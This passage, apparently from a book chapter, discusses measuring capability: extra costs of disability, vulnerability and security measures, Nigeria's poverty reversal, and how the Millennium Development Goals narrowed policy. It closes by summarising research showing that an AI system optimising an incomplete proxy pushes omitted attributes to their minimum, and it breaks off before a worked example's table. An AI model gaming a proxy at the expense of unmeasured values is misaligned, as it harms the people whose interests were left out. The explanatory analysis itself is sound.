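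Paying clinics for improved scores would create stronger incentives, and a clinic could be paid for improvements it didn't cause without anyone lying. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (2014), Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues gave people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and found only moderate consistency, somewhat lower than for measures of health. If a clinic enrolled people with unusually low scores, many would probably score higher the next time whatever the clinic did. A comparison group would reveal this, but routine payment schemes often lack one.

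If low scores entitled people to help, patients would have a reason to understate what they are able to do. A man who reports no independence, instead of independence in a few things, lowers his score by 0.077 and looks like someone a sufficiency rule is meant to help. Decision rules can adjust for some of this, as in the Kenyan experiment discussed later, but it is difficult to estimate how much adjustment these answers need, because no record shows how much friendship a person could have, whereas an inspector can check whether a house has a dirt floor.

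## The extra costs of disability as an estimate of conversion factors

Income is easier to check than friendship. It also partly reflects the options people don't take, because the same money could pay for many different lives. But some people get much less out of a given sum than others do, which weakens income as a measure of capability. Economists have tried to estimate these differences to adjust incomes for them, and disability is one of the cases they have studied most closely.

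Sen distinguished two ways disability makes people poorer. *Earning and Conversion Handicaps and the Welfare Economics of Disability* (2012) traces his terms for them to 2004. The "earning handicap" is the income people lose because they can't find work or are paid less. The "conversion handicap" is the extra money they need to live as well as others, for instance because they have to take taxis or pay a carer. It reflects a conversion factor, like the parasite in the rice example. In his 1979 lecture, Sen criticized Rawls for overlooking this handicap, as Terzi (2012) explains in *What metric of justice for disabled people*.

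*The Earnings and Conversion Gaps for Persons with Disabilities* (Mahal, Karan and colleagues, 2024) estimated both handicaps for India. In a survey from 2011–12, men who could not do at least one of six basic things, such as see or walk a kilometre, were 29 percentage points less likely to work than similar men. Those who did work earned about a quarter less. Households with a disabled member also had to spend 12 per cent more than other households to reach the same standard of living. Ordinary poverty statistics reflect the lost earnings but not this extra cost.

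### From savings to extra costs

The extra cost of disability is hard to measure by asking disabled people what they spend because of their disability. Few know what their heating or laundry would cost if they were not disabled, and those with little money can't spend much on anything. Richard Berthoud and two colleagues proposed an alternative in 1993, now called the standard-of-living method. It compares households with the same income and attributes any lower standard of living in those with a disabled member to the costs of disability.

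The simplest version is

*S* = *aY* + *bD* + other terms.

Here *S* is an indicator of the household's standard of living, *Y* is its income, and *D* is 1 if it has a disabled member and 0 if not. The other terms allow for things like age, region and number of children. Income raises living standards, so *a* is positive, and disability lowers them, so *b* is negative. The extra cost *E* is the additional income that would bring a disabled household up to the level of a similar household without disability:

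*a*(*Y* + *E*) + *b* = *aY*, so *E* = −*b*/*a*.

If an extra £10 a week raises *S* by 0.1 and disability lowers it by 0.4, the extra cost is £40 a week, for rich and poor households alike.

A logarithm of income, as in the HDI, tends to fit the data better. The equation becomes *S* = *a* ln *Y* + *bD* + other terms, and

*a* ln(*Y* + *E*) + *b* = *a* ln *Y*, so *E* = *Y* × (e^(−*b*/*a*) − 1).

The extra cost is now a proportion of income. When −*b*/*a* is small, this proportion is close to −*b*/*a*, and researchers commonly publish that simpler figure.

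Zaidi and Burchardt's *Comparing incomes when needs differ* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005) applied the logarithmic version to a large British household survey from 1996/97. The indicator *S* was whether the household had any savings, and *D* was a severity score from 0 to 22 instead of a yes-or-no variable. One man who had trouble reading newsprint, recognising a friend across the road and following a conversation against background noise scored 1.5.

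For single people below pension age, they estimated *a* at 0.753 and the effect of each point of severity at −0.035. For someone in this group with a severity score of 9 and the group's average income of £170 a week, *b* is 9 × −0.035 = −0.315, and −*b*/*a* is 0.418. The simpler figure is 0.418 × 170, or about £71 a week. The full formula gives 170 × (e^0.418 − 1), or about £88 a week.

The table shows Zaidi and Burchardt's published weekly costs, which are based on the simpler figure. Amounts are in 2001 prices, and income is each group's average after housing costs. Where both partners are disabled, each has the score shown.

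| Household | Income | Score 3 | Score 9 | Score 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, below pension age | £170 | £23 | £70 | £133 |
| Couple, below pension age, one disabled | £392 | £51 | £152 | £287 |
| Couple, below pension age, both disabled | £405 | £97 | £292 | £551 |
| Single pensioner | £122 | £28 | £86 | £162 |
| Pensioner couple, one disabled | £273 | £24 | £71 | £135 |
| Pensioner couple, both disabled | £276 | £20 | £60 | £113 |

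These estimates are imprecise. For single people below pension age, the cost per point of severity is 4.6 per cent of income, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.5.

The simpler figure also gives impossible results when disability is severe. The younger couple with two severely disabled partners has costs of £551 a week on an income of £405, so deducting the costs would leave them with minus £146. The logarithmic equation never produces a negative income. It implies that the couple lives about as well as a couple without disabilities on 405 × e^(−1.347), or £105 a week, which is very low but possible.

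### Poverty rates before and after

Zaidi and Burchardt deducted the estimated costs from household incomes and counted people as poor if they had less than 60 per cent of the median. The poverty rate among disabled people rose from 35.1 to 60.8 per cent, and the rate for the whole population from 25.1 to 28.1 per cent. The 60.8 is probably too high because the simpler figure is always larger than the cost the logarithmic equation implies. But part of the increase doesn't depend on the method. Official incomes included state benefits meant to cover the costs of disability, and removing these alone raised the rate among disabled people to 42.2 per cent.

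*A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled* (Kuklys 2004) sets out the assumptions under which needs-adjusted income can represent a person's capability set, and estimates that income for British households. Sen quoted Kuklys's poverty rates in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In the whole population, 17.9 per cent lived in families below the poverty line. Among people in families with a disabled member, the rate was 23.1 per cent before adjusting income for the extra costs of disability and 47.4 per cent after. On these figures, the conversion handicap accounts for far more of the additional poverty than the earning handicap does.

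Recent estimates for rich countries are even higher. *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability* (Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon, 2025) puts the average cost in Ireland at 59 per cent of disposable income, or 555 euros a week, and at 93 per cent for households with a severely disabled member. Deducting the average cost from income raised the poverty rate of disabled people from 24 to 75 per cent. Here too the deduction looks too large. The Irish coefficients are 1.369 for log income and −0.805 for disability, so a disabled household's income is worth e^(−0.805/1.369), or 56 per cent, of the same income in a household without a disabled member. The right deduction would then be 44 per cent.

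The disability charity Scope calculated an average extra cost of 1,095 pounds a month for the United Kingdom in its *Disability Price Tag 2025*. The 2024 edition put the cost at 1,010 pounds, or 67 per cent of household income. *The extra costs of disability in Chile* uses the same method and finds 46 per cent.

In India, which is much poorer, Mahal and colleagues found extra costs of 12 per cent in the 2011–12 survey and 26 per cent in one from 2017–18. The later survey is probably the better guide because it covered more possessions and more kinds of disability, although it included only households with someone aged 45 or over. For a family at the poverty line, even 12 per cent came to about 11,400 rupees a year at 2023 prices, while government support is roughly 3,400 rupees per disabled person, according to one recent estimate.

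### Do these figures measure conversion?

Much of the gap between the two Indian figures comes from the choice of indicator. Mahal and colleagues measured living standards by possessions and housing, and the later survey covered more items, which made it easier to tell households apart. When the researchers rebuilt the later index using only the items in the earlier survey, the two estimates for households with one disabled member nearly matched. In Britain, the indicator hardly mattered for single people below pension age, whose cost per point of severity was 4.6 per cent of income using savings and 4.1 per cent using consumer durables. For couples with one disabled partner, it was 4.3 per cent using savings but only 1.3 per cent using durables, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

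Zaidi and Burchardt answer that the indicator need only respond to income and consist of items that disabled people want no more or less than others do. It doesn't have to cover everything that makes a life go well. An index of many items helps because a difference in taste for any one item matters less. Savings are a riskier indicator. A disabled person who expects a shorter life may save less, and the method would count the lower savings as a cost of disability, much as the latent-variable models count enthusiasm for school as capability.

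The estimate also depends on how disability is defined. *Estimating the extra costs of disability*, which covers people aged 50 to 65 in 15 European countries, found a cost of 44 per cent of income when disability was defined as an adult in the household reporting a disability that affected work, and 30 per cent when it was defined as an adult receiving disability benefits. A government setting benefit levels could choose the definition that gives the lower estimate.

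A harder problem is that poverty and disability cause each other. Sen and James Wolfensohn, then president of the World Bank, point out in *Helping disabled people come out of the shadows* that malnutrition and a lack of clean water can lead to blindness. A family that has been poor for decades is more likely to include a disabled person and to own very little, whatever disability costs it now. A comparison based on current income can also mistake past lost wages for a higher cost of living, as it would for a woman who lost her job when she became disabled ten years ago and has since used up her savings.

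Controlling for education and home ownership removes some of this bias. Following the same households before and after someone becomes disabled, as Zaidi and Burchardt suggested, would remove more. Doorley and colleagues report that earlier Irish research that followed households over time found a cost of 18 to 30 per cent for people whose chronic illness limited their daily activities, about half their own estimate of 59 per cent or less. The earlier data come from 1995 to 2001 and the definitions differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to bias, but 59 per cent may well be too high as a measure of conversion alone.

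### Needs that money doesn't meet

Other problems make the estimates too low. Researchers disagree about whether the method captures unmet need. Doorley and colleagues say it does and consider this its greatest strength, but *Estimating the magnitude and scope of disability-related direct costs* (Banks, Morris and colleagues, 2025), a review of 75 studies, lists the failure to capture unmet need among the method's limitations.

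Both seem to be partly right, depending on what the household goes without. If a family pays for a carer and then can't afford to heat the house, the Irish index picks up the lack of heating and the estimated cost rises. If no carer is available and the family spends the money on heating, it looks as comfortable as its neighbours and the estimated cost is zero. The family's need is the same in both cases. An agency told to reduce the estimated cost of disability could therefore do it by making the things disabled people need harder to buy, for example by closing the only shop in town that sells wheelchairs.

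This may help explain why the Indian figures are so much lower than the Irish ones. Mahal and colleagues also interviewed people in eight villages, some of whom said that local health facilities often lacked the services they needed. Measuring what households buy doesn't solve the problem. Doorley and colleagues also tried this and found that a disabled adult needed only 9 per cent more than a non-disabled adult, although the spending survey was old and seems to have missed many disabled people.

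An alternative is to list what a person with a particular disability would need to take part in society, and to price those items. Mont et al. (2023), in *Methods for Estimating the Impact of Disability Costs for Designing Inclusive Policies*, distinguish this from measuring what people currently spend. Experts usually write the list, and groups of disabled people correct it. Banks and colleagues consider this the only approach so far that accounts for unmet need, but in its present form it can't produce an average for a whole population. Somebody also has to decide how much participation is enough.

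Some needs can't be met with any amount of personal income. If the town library has steps and no ramp, a wheelchair user can't get in, however rich she is. Sen and Wolfensohn observe that many countries have redesigned high kerbs at little cost. Banks and colleagues similarly note that parents can pay for a tutor, but only a government can make the school system inclusive. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff notes that cash is only one of many things disabled people ask of the state.

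Defenders of the method can reply that it was never meant to cover all this. Mahal and colleagues say explicitly that they are measuring living conditions, not well-being. Governments also need a figure when they set cash benefits, which is a good reason to publish the estimates. But using adjusted income as an optimization target would push an agency towards cash even where a ramp would be cheaper and better. If the agency treated each person's conversion factor as fixed, it would pay for taxis every year without considering whether to lower the kerb.

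### Two people and one budget

Suppose these problems were solved, and an agency knew exactly how well each person converts income into capability. It has £100 a week to divide between two invented people, Asha and Bram, who have no other income. Each pound gives Asha one unit of capability and Bram, who is disabled, half a unit, which is close to the 56 per cent implied by the Irish coefficients. The table shows how the agency would divide the money under five rules.

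| Rule | Money for Asha | Money for Bram | Asha's capability | Bram's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum | £100 | £0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximize the sum of square roots | £67 | £33 | 67 | 17 |
| Maximize the sum of logarithms | £50 | £50 | 50 | 25 |
| Bring both up to 30 units | £30 | £60 | 30 | 30 |
| Help whoever has less | £33 | £67 | 33 | 33 |

An agency that maximizes the sum gives Bram nothing, because every pound does twice as much for Asha. Sen used this kind of case against utilitarianism in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). He proposed that if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, a just division must give the first person more income than the second.

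Economists usually build in some concern for equality by making each further unit of capability count for less, for example by taking its square root or logarithm. With square roots, Bram still gets less money than Asha. With logarithms, his disability doesn't affect how the money is divided, so they get equal amounts and he ends up with half her capability. He gets more money than Asha only if the rule favours the worse-off more strongly than logarithms do.

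The threshold rule gives Bram twice as much as Asha and leaves £10 over, but only because the budget is big enough to bring both of them to the threshold. If the agency had £40 and wanted as many people as possible to have at least 30 units, it would bring Asha up to the threshold and leave Bram with £10, for the same reason that the poverty index favoured Rosa over Samuel. A rule that gives priority to whoever has less would give Bram the larger share of any budget. Some proposed objectives for AI agents also include this kind of priority.

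The choice of scale can matter as much as the rule. If the agency maximizes the sum of *S*, the living-standard indicator in the logarithmic equation, it ignores disability and splits the money equally, because disability lowers *S* by a fixed amount that no payment changes. If it instead converts the same estimates into equivalent incomes and maximizes their sum, it gives Asha all the money. Savings data can show that one household lives better than another, but not which of these two scales the agency should add up.

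Better measurement can therefore leave Bram worse off. Suppose the agency maximizes the sum of square roots and at first assumes that everyone converts income equally well. It gives each of them £50, and Bram has 25 units of capability. When the agency learns the correct conversion factors, it cuts Bram's payment to £33, and he loses a third of his capability. Under the threshold rule, the same information helps him. At first the agency pays him £30, wrongly believing that this is enough, and he has only 15 units. Once it knows how he converts income, it pays him £60 and he reaches 30.

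## Capabilities that can be lost: Nigeria's reversal and the measurement of security

Bram's 30 units of capability would be worth less to him if the agency might stop paying next year, but the measures discussed so far do not account for that risk. Nigeria shows how much can be lost in a few years. On comparable data, its multidimensional poverty rate fell from 42.3 per cent in 2013 to 33 per cent in 2021, then rose to 38.7 per cent in 2024, according to the journalist Abu-bashal (2026), in *BM*. The number of poor people rose by 17.9 million between 2021 and 2024, which allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) describes as the largest increase in any country, compared with 5.3 million in Afghanistan. About a quarter of Nigeria's increase came from population growth and the rest from the higher poverty rate.

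The index rose from 0.175 in 2021 to 0.208 in 2024. Dividing these values by the poverty rates gives an average intensity of 0.53 in 2021 and 0.54 in 2024, so the index rose mainly because a larger share of people were poor, not because poor people had more deprivations. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Without the adjustments that make the surveys comparable, the 2024 poverty rate is 48.7 per cent, about ten points above the adjusted rate, and this difference is larger than the rise in the rate since 2021.

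### Warnings before the turn

The MPI was still improving in 2021, so it gave no warning. Many of its indicators, such as completed schooling, housing materials and household assets, can stay the same for years after a family's income falls.

The reversal appeared earlier in average consumption, which fell by 6.7 per cent between 2019 and 2023, according to World Bank figures cited by Finance in Africa. The share of Nigerians below the national poverty line rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to a projected 61 per cent in 2025, with three quarters of the increase before 2023. Nigeria's new government ended the petrol subsidy and freed the exchange rate only in 2023, so those reforms can't explain most of the rise. The Presidency has called the figures "unrealistic".

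A modest fall in average consumption could do so much damage partly because many Nigerians lived just above the poverty line. According to the World Bank, 39.1 per cent of Nigerians lived on less than 1.90 dollars a day in 2018/19. Another 31.9 per cent, whom the bank described as vulnerable, lived on between 1.90 and 3.20 dollars. In its 2022 poverty assessment, the bank warned that many Nigerians who were not poor were "only one small shock away" from poverty, according to 21st Century Chronicle's *Many non-poor Nigerians risk falling into poverty*.

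The World Bank saw the danger but badly underestimated the outcome. The same assessment projected a poverty rate of 42.6 per cent for 2022, according to BusinessDay. The bank's later figures are 56 per cent for 2023, 61 per cent for 2024 and 63 per cent for 2025, as allAfrica (2026) reports. The forecast allowed for the pandemic, but the bank now also lists severe food insecurity, inflation and violent conflict among the shocks that hit the country. Estimating how many people a shock would push into poverty is much easier than predicting which shocks will come.

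### Insecurity as a present disadvantage

A Nigerian family that was just above the poverty line in 2021 lost something when it fell below the line in 2023. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit would add that the family was already disadvantaged in 2021. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they revise the capability approach to say that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". On this view, a capability is secure only if people can count on keeping it without undue risk or sacrifice.

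Wolff gives the example of two workers with the same pay, one on a permanent contract and the other on temporary ones. The temporary worker is worse off even if she is never out of work. In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), he listed several ways in which risk harms people before anything goes wrong. They worry, they pay for insurance or avoid one danger by accepting a worse one, and they put off plans, like a man who can't prudently borrow for his wedding until he has a steady job. Wolff also thinks that merely being at risk makes people worse off, even if they don't know it, though he accepts that this is controversial. It is hard to say what a man has lost if his house stands on unstable ground but he never learns this and it never collapses. But the other harms are enough for the argument, and researchers could measure most of them.

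People can also keep one functioning by sacrificing another. Wolff borrows Sen's example of honey gatherers in Bengal who risk death from tigers so that their families can eat. Nigerian households were making less drastic sacrifices before the country's MPI trend reversed. The World Bank's *Deep structural reforms guided by evidence are urgently needed to lift millions* (2022) reports that they coped with shocks by cutting back on education and food. The MPI registers a child who leaves school, but not a family that borrows at a ruinous interest rate to keep the child there.

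Debt of that kind may be what Wolff and de-Shalit call a corrosive disadvantage, one that leads to others. *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff, 2013) also gives homelessness and drug addiction as examples. A fertile functioning, by contrast, makes other functionings easier to achieve. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest that having supportive friends is one, though they call this speculation.

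If they are right, an agency can harm people by improving what it measures. In the 1960s and 1970s, British governments moved people from slums to tower blocks with better heating, kitchens and sanitation. Wolff told Berges that this improved most residents' lives on the whole but broke up their communities, which led to loneliness, ill health and addiction. An index of housing quality would have recorded the better housing but not these harms.

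Wolff and de-Shalit developed their account partly through 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they showed interviewees a list of functionings and invited open-ended comments. They deliberately avoided a uniform questionnaire and did not aim for statistically significant results. Interviews like these can show that security belongs on the list, but not how much weight it should have against health or schooling.

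### Measuring the risk of a fall

Suppose *y* is what a household will have next year and *z* is the threshold below which it counts as poor. P stands for probability, and E for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. Economists commonly use three measures of vulnerability:

- the probability of falling below the threshold, *V*0 = P(*y* < *z*)
- the expected shortfall, *V*1 = E[max(*z* − *y*, 0)] / *z*
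- the share of people who are now in a band just above the poverty line.

The band is the simplest measure, because it needs only one survey and no forecast. For the MPI, OPHI counts people as vulnerable if their deprivation score is at least 20 per cent but below the poverty cutoff of one third. In Nigeria, 18.1 per cent of people were in this band in 2024. Of the four people in the earlier MPI example, Tara is in the band with 5/18. Victor is below it with 3/18, or about 17 per cent, but if someone in his household became undernourished, his score would rise to 6/18 and he would be poor. The band measures how close people are to the cutoff, not how likely they are to cross it, so a pensioner with a guaranteed income and a trader in a war zone can have the same score.

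*V*0 measures that likelihood, but it is a dangerous optimization target because an agency minimizing it would push poor households into harmful gambles. If the threshold is 100 and a household is certain to have 90, *V*0 is 1. A gamble that leaves the household with either 110 or 50, at even odds, cuts *V*0 to 0.5, even though it lowers the household's expected amount to 80 and raises *V*1 from 0.10 to 0.25.

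*V*1 removes that incentive, but it scores a certain 80 the same as an even chance of 60 or 100. Squaring the shortfalls before averaging them, as the *M*2 poverty measure does, ranks the certain 80 higher.

Both *V*0 and *V*1 require a forecast, ideally based on panel data, which follow the same households over time. The surveys behind the MPI sample different households in each round. Nigeria's increase of nearly 6 percentage points could therefore mean that 6 per cent of people became poor and nobody stopped being poor, or that 20 per cent became poor and 14 per cent stopped being poor.

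With a single survey, researchers can estimate *V*0 only by assuming that the differences between similar households today show what could happen to any one of them next year. A panel with two rounds shows real changes, but only one per household, so researchers still have to pool similar households. They need several more rounds to estimate how much one household's fortunes vary, and even then reporting errors can look like risk. If a farmer forgets to mention two sacks of millet one year, his harvests will seem less stable than they are.

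*V*1 needs the most data because it depends on how far households fall in bad years, which are rare. A three-year panel has an 86 per cent chance of missing a drought that strikes one year in twenty.

Predicting who will become poor is harder than predicting how many people will. The World Bank expected many of the new poor to come from households just above the poverty line, which is plausible, but national poverty rates can't confirm it. Even exact probabilities would leave a lot of uncertainty about individual families. If 1,000 families each have a 30 per cent chance of becoming poor, about 700 of them won't, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

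Household probabilities also don't show whether people will become poor at the same time. If 100 families each have a 20 per cent risk, twenty of them might become poor every year, or all of them might once in five years. *V*0 is the same in both cases, but in the first the other eighty families may be able to help.

### Selling the goats

In an invented example, a poor harvest has left each farming family with 80 units of capability this year, below the threshold of 100. Each family owns goats worth 30 units. An agency can afford either to pay each family a grant of 30 units or to organize a market where the families sell their goats, which would cost the agency 5 units per family. Any money it doesn't spend goes back to the finance ministry. Next year each family will have 105 units if the weather is normal, but there is a one-in-five chance of a drought that would leave it with 70 before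 it sells any goats.

| Per family | Grant | Goat market |
|---|---|---|
| Capability this year | 110 | 110 |
| Cost to the agency | 30 | 5 |
| Goats left, in units | 30 | 0 |
| Capability next year in a drought | 100 | 70 |
| *V*0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| *V*1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| This year's capability minus next year's expected shortfall, in units | 110 | 104 |

A yearly index gives both policies the same score, so an agency judged on the index and its own costs prefers the market, which uses 5 units of public money. Subtracting next year's expected shortfall puts the grant ahead. The market also uses up 30 units' worth of the families' own goats, which the yearly index doesn't count, so its total cost is 35 units, against 30 for the grant.

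The choice of risk measure matters too. The vulnerable band is the same under both policies, since every family has 110 units this year. If a drought makes all the families sell at once and the price of goats halves, those who received the grant will have only 85 units. *V*0 is then 0.20 under both policies, but *V*1 is 0.03 with the grant and 0.06 with the market.

### The Planetary Hazards Index

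UNDP's 2026 *Human Development Report* introduced a Planetary Hazards Index, which measures people's exposure to floods, wildfires, tropical cyclones, drought, very heavy rain, and dangerous heat and humidity (counted as one hazard). *Towards Peace with Nature*, a UNDP preview that used an earlier name for the index, describes a tool with one indicator per hazard that works at scales from the whole world to very small areas. It is meant to identify places where serious hazards and low human development coincide, so that governments can prepare before a disaster. UNDP finds that countries and areas with a lower HDI tend to be more exposed. People there already have less by the HDI's measure, and what they have is probably also less secure.

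UNDP calls the index a pilot and publishes it alongside the HDI, so a country's HDI score still doesn't fall when its people face greater danger. An index of exposure also leaves out how well people can cope, so it would give the farming families the same drought score whether or not they still had their goats.

Accounting for people's ability to cope greatly reduces the number counted as at high risk from climate hazards. *One-Fifth of the World's Population Is at High Risk of Climate-Related Hazards* (World Bank, 2026) combines exposure to droughts, floods, heatwaves and cyclones with data on household vulnerability. It finds that 4.5 billion people, more than half the world's population, can expect to experience these hazards at dangerous intensities, but only about a fifth of the world's population is at high risk once vulnerability is included.

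Exposure would also make a poor target for officials. A local government can't stop cyclones, and building a shelter doesn't change how often they come. The surest way to reduce the number of people exposed is to move them, which could do the same harm as the British tower blocks. The six hazards also leave out conflict and inflation, two of the shocks that hit Nigeria.

### Risks that people choose

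Some people know they live on a flood plain and want to stay. A measure that weights security heavily will give them a lower score for that choice, as it will for many other risks that people take willingly.

Suppose Amina has a job that gives her 110 units of capability, and she wants to leave it to open a shop. The shop has a 70 per cent chance of giving her 150 units and a 30 per cent chance of giving her 80. Her average would rise to 129, but her expected shortfall below a threshold of 100 would be 6 units. If a measure subtracts *w* times the expected shortfall from the average, the shop scores higher than the job as long as *w* is below 19/6, or about 3.2. An agency that used a weight of 4 would refuse her a loan. Some proposed objectives for AI agents contain a similar preference for reliable options.

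In this case, a moderate weight lets an agency protect families' reserves without blocking Amina's shop, because any weight above zero is enough to reject the goat market. But no single weight will suit every shop and shopkeeper.

It is better to measure the security of people's options than the security of what they choose. If Amina could go back to her old job, her capability set would still contain 110 units after the shop failed, and her position would resemble that of the person who is fasting. A trader with the same unstable income and no job to return to is in real danger. We can't distinguish the two from income data alone, for the same reason that we couldn't distinguish Alta from Baja from attendance figures.

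Whether people chose the risk doesn't settle the matter either. The honey gatherers choose to enter the forest, but their families would go hungry if they didn't. Wolff suggests asking whether it is reasonable to expect people to bear the consequences of their choice, given how the alternatives would have affected them and others. By that test, Amina can reasonably be expected to bear much of her own risk, but the honey gatherers can't be expected to bear theirs.

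Applying the test means investigating people's circumstances, which can harm them. Wolff told Berges that his mother, after an industrial injury, had to undress every year in front of a panel of doctors who decided how disabled she was. She kept her benefit but found the process humiliating.

With insurance, the agency would not need to decide whose risks were freely chosen. Paying Amina 20 units if her shop fails would cost 6 units on average and remove her expected shortfall, and she could still open the shop. The payment might lead other people to open riskier shops, so the agency would have to limit it.

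## The Millennium Development Goals and what a chosen list leaves out

Capability measures tend to leave out other things besides security. The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), eight goals the United Nations set for 2015, show what can happen to things left off a list that governments and donors pursue for years.

### From a declaration to a list

During the 1990s, UN conferences on children, education, food, population and women's rights each produced a long agenda. The Millennium Declaration of 2000 drew on these agendas and also promised to promote democracy, free media and the rights of migrants. A year later, UN officials turned parts of it into goals with numerical targets and statistical indicators. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) explains that the officials accepted very few targets without agreed indicators and robust data. The goals therefore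 left out democracy, free media and migrants' rights.

The officials introduced the goals to "harmonize reporting" on the Declaration. But by 2005 the UN was telling poor countries to change their poverty strategies to reach the targets in time. A list meant to describe progress had become an optimization target. The list stayed the same apart from a few late additions, such as a target for employment.

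Fukuda-Parr and Yamin coordinated 11 studies of how particular goals and targets affected policy. The table shows how aid commitments from rich countries changed, as yearly averages in 2011 dollars and as shares of all aid that donors assign to particular sectors.

| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2007–2011 | Share, 1995–2000 | Share, 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion | 1% | 7% |
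| Education | $3.6 billion | $9.6 billion | 10% | 12% |
| Water and sanitation | $3.6 billion | $5.9 billion | 10% | 7% |
| Agriculture | $2.8 billion | $4.6 billion | 7% | 5% |

HIV gained most, but the study of that goal argues that HIV's prominence was largely a cause of its listing, not a result. Activists had already won attention and some funding for HIV, and they used that strength to get it onto the list. Being on the list also did not guarantee money. Water had its own target, yet its share of aid fell. Hunger had one too, but donors did not make farming a higher priority until food prices soared in 2008.

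The goals also narrowed the subjects they covered. The gender goal kept one of the 13 points in the agenda that governments had agreed at the 1995 women's conference in Beijing. Measles vaccination was one of three indicators for child mortality, although measles caused only about 4 per cent of deaths among children under five, partly because so many children get the vaccine. The studies make a good case that the list narrowed what governments and donors talked about, but they provide less evidence of how people's lives would have gone without the list.

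### Enrolment and learning

The target for schooling was that by 2015 all children would "be able to complete a full course of primary schooling". That describes a capability, but the indicators recorded outcomes: primary enrolment, the share of first-year pupils who reached the last grade, and literacy among people aged 15 to 24. In *Education targets, indicators and a post-2015 development agenda*, Unterhalter (2013) contrasts this with the six goals that a conference in Dakar agreed in April 2000. Those included early childhood education, adult literacy and measurable improvements in learning.

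Youth literacy does measure learning, but with a long delay. A child who started school at six in 2001 didn't enter the 15–24 age group until 2010, whereas a minister could raise enrolment within a year. Schools often received a grant for each registered pupil, which, as Unterhalter points out, rewarded them for registering children and not for teaching them.

School enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 52 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2000 and 80 per cent in 2015, according to *The Millennium Development Goals Report 2015*. The number of primary-age children out of school worldwide fell from 100 million in 2000 to 57 million in 2015. Poorer children often gained less than these totals suggest. In Ghana, where enrolment grew quickly, young adults from the poorest fifth of the population averaged 4.2 years of schooling in 2008, compared with 7.9 nationally.

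Many of the children in school were learning little. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that 53 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text by age 10, a condition it calls learning poverty. Its 2022 estimate, after the pandemic closed schools, was 70 per cent. The Express Tribune's *Learning poverty deepens as 77% of 10-year-olds fail basic reading tests* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of the 10-year-olds in a recent survey in Pakistan could not read such a text.

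The World Bank's indicator combines schooling and learning. If *o* is the share of children out of school and *d* is the share of pupils who can't read at the minimum level, then

learning poverty = *o* + (1 − *o*) × *d*.

The United Nations' *Goal 2* gives an enrolment rate of 91 per cent for developing regions in 2015, so *o* was about 9 per cent. With learning poverty at 53 per cent, *d* comes to about 48 per cent. If the enrolment target had been met in full and the new pupils had learned as well as the others, learning poverty would have fallen only from 53 to 48 per cent.

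It is hard to tell how much of this we can attribute to the goals. African enrolment rose by 0.8 percentage points a year in the 1990s and by 1.3 points a year afterwards, which is what we would expect if the goals helped. But, like Mexico's budget formula, the goals took effect everywhere at once, and debt relief and economic growth could also have raised enrolment. Jan Vandemoortele, who helped to create the goals, says the targets came from extrapolating global trends, so the world might have come close to some of them anyway. Progress also stalled before the deadline. The World Bank found that primary completion in developing countries had been stuck at 91 per cent since 2009.

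The effect on learning is even harder to establish. In 1990, the education statistics available to governments and the UN did not cover what children learned, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Average results can also fall without any school getting worse, because expanding enrolment brings in pupils from poorer homes, though that is unlikely to be the main explanation everywhere. In a Senegalese assessment that Unterhalter cites, 88 per cent of children in poor living conditions failed the test, but so did 76 per cent of those in good conditions. The goals gave governments little reason to check whether pupils were learning, but it is unknown whether pupils learned less because of them.

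### Why rewarded tasks crowd out others

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* how rewarding one task can harm another. Suppose a head teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary. She spends some of that time persuading families to enrol their children and the rest teaching. The education ministry can count pupils but can't observe how much they learn.

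If recruiting pupils and teaching them are equally tiring, a head teacher on a fixed salary doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she may as well follow the ministry's request to recruit for 10 hours and teach for 30. Once the ministry adds a payment for each pupil enrolled, however small, an hour of recruiting earns her more than an hour of teaching, and she recruits for all 40 hours. If enrolment without learning is worthless, the ministry does better to pay only the salary.

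This extreme result holds only if the two tasks compete for the same hours and the teacher has no preference between them. A teacher who cares about her pupils would shift fewer hours. Rewarding enrolment can even improve learning if one activity helps both, as when free school meals attract children and help them concentrate.

Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores, which might draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A reading target would correct the omission in the MDGs but could similarly draw effort away from what it doesn't measure.

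### What happens to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends this concern to an AI system that pursues an incomplete objective. Its model makes the following assumptions.

- People care about several attributes of the world, and they are better off whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so lowering any one of them makes room to raise another.
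- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system's proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

They prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state would not be final.

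That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. But a second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, optimization ends below any given level of welfare if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, the conditions require that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because ever larger gains in one attribute stop making up for losses in another.

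An example shows the typical course. A ministry divides 100 units of resources among enrolment, learning and safety at school. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each attribute has diminishing returns, and no amount can fall below zero. Enrolment starts very low, and the ministry's target counts only enrolment. The table assumes that the ministry takes equally from learning and safety to raise it.

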